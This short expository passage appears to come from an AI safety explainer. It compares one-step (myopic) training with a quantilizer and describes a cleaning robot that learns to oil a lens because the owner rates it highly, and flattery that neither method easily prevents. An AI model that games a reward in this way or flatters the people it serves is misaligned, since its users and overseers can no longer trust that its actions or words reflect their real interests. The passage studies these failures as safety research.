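Some combinations look promising on paper because the methods fail in different cases. If the owner gives oiling the lens an 8, a one-step robot would learn to do it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most one time in ten, if trusted cleaners do it one time in a thousand. Flattery is harder for both methods to prevent, because it fits inside a single step and is common in human conversation.
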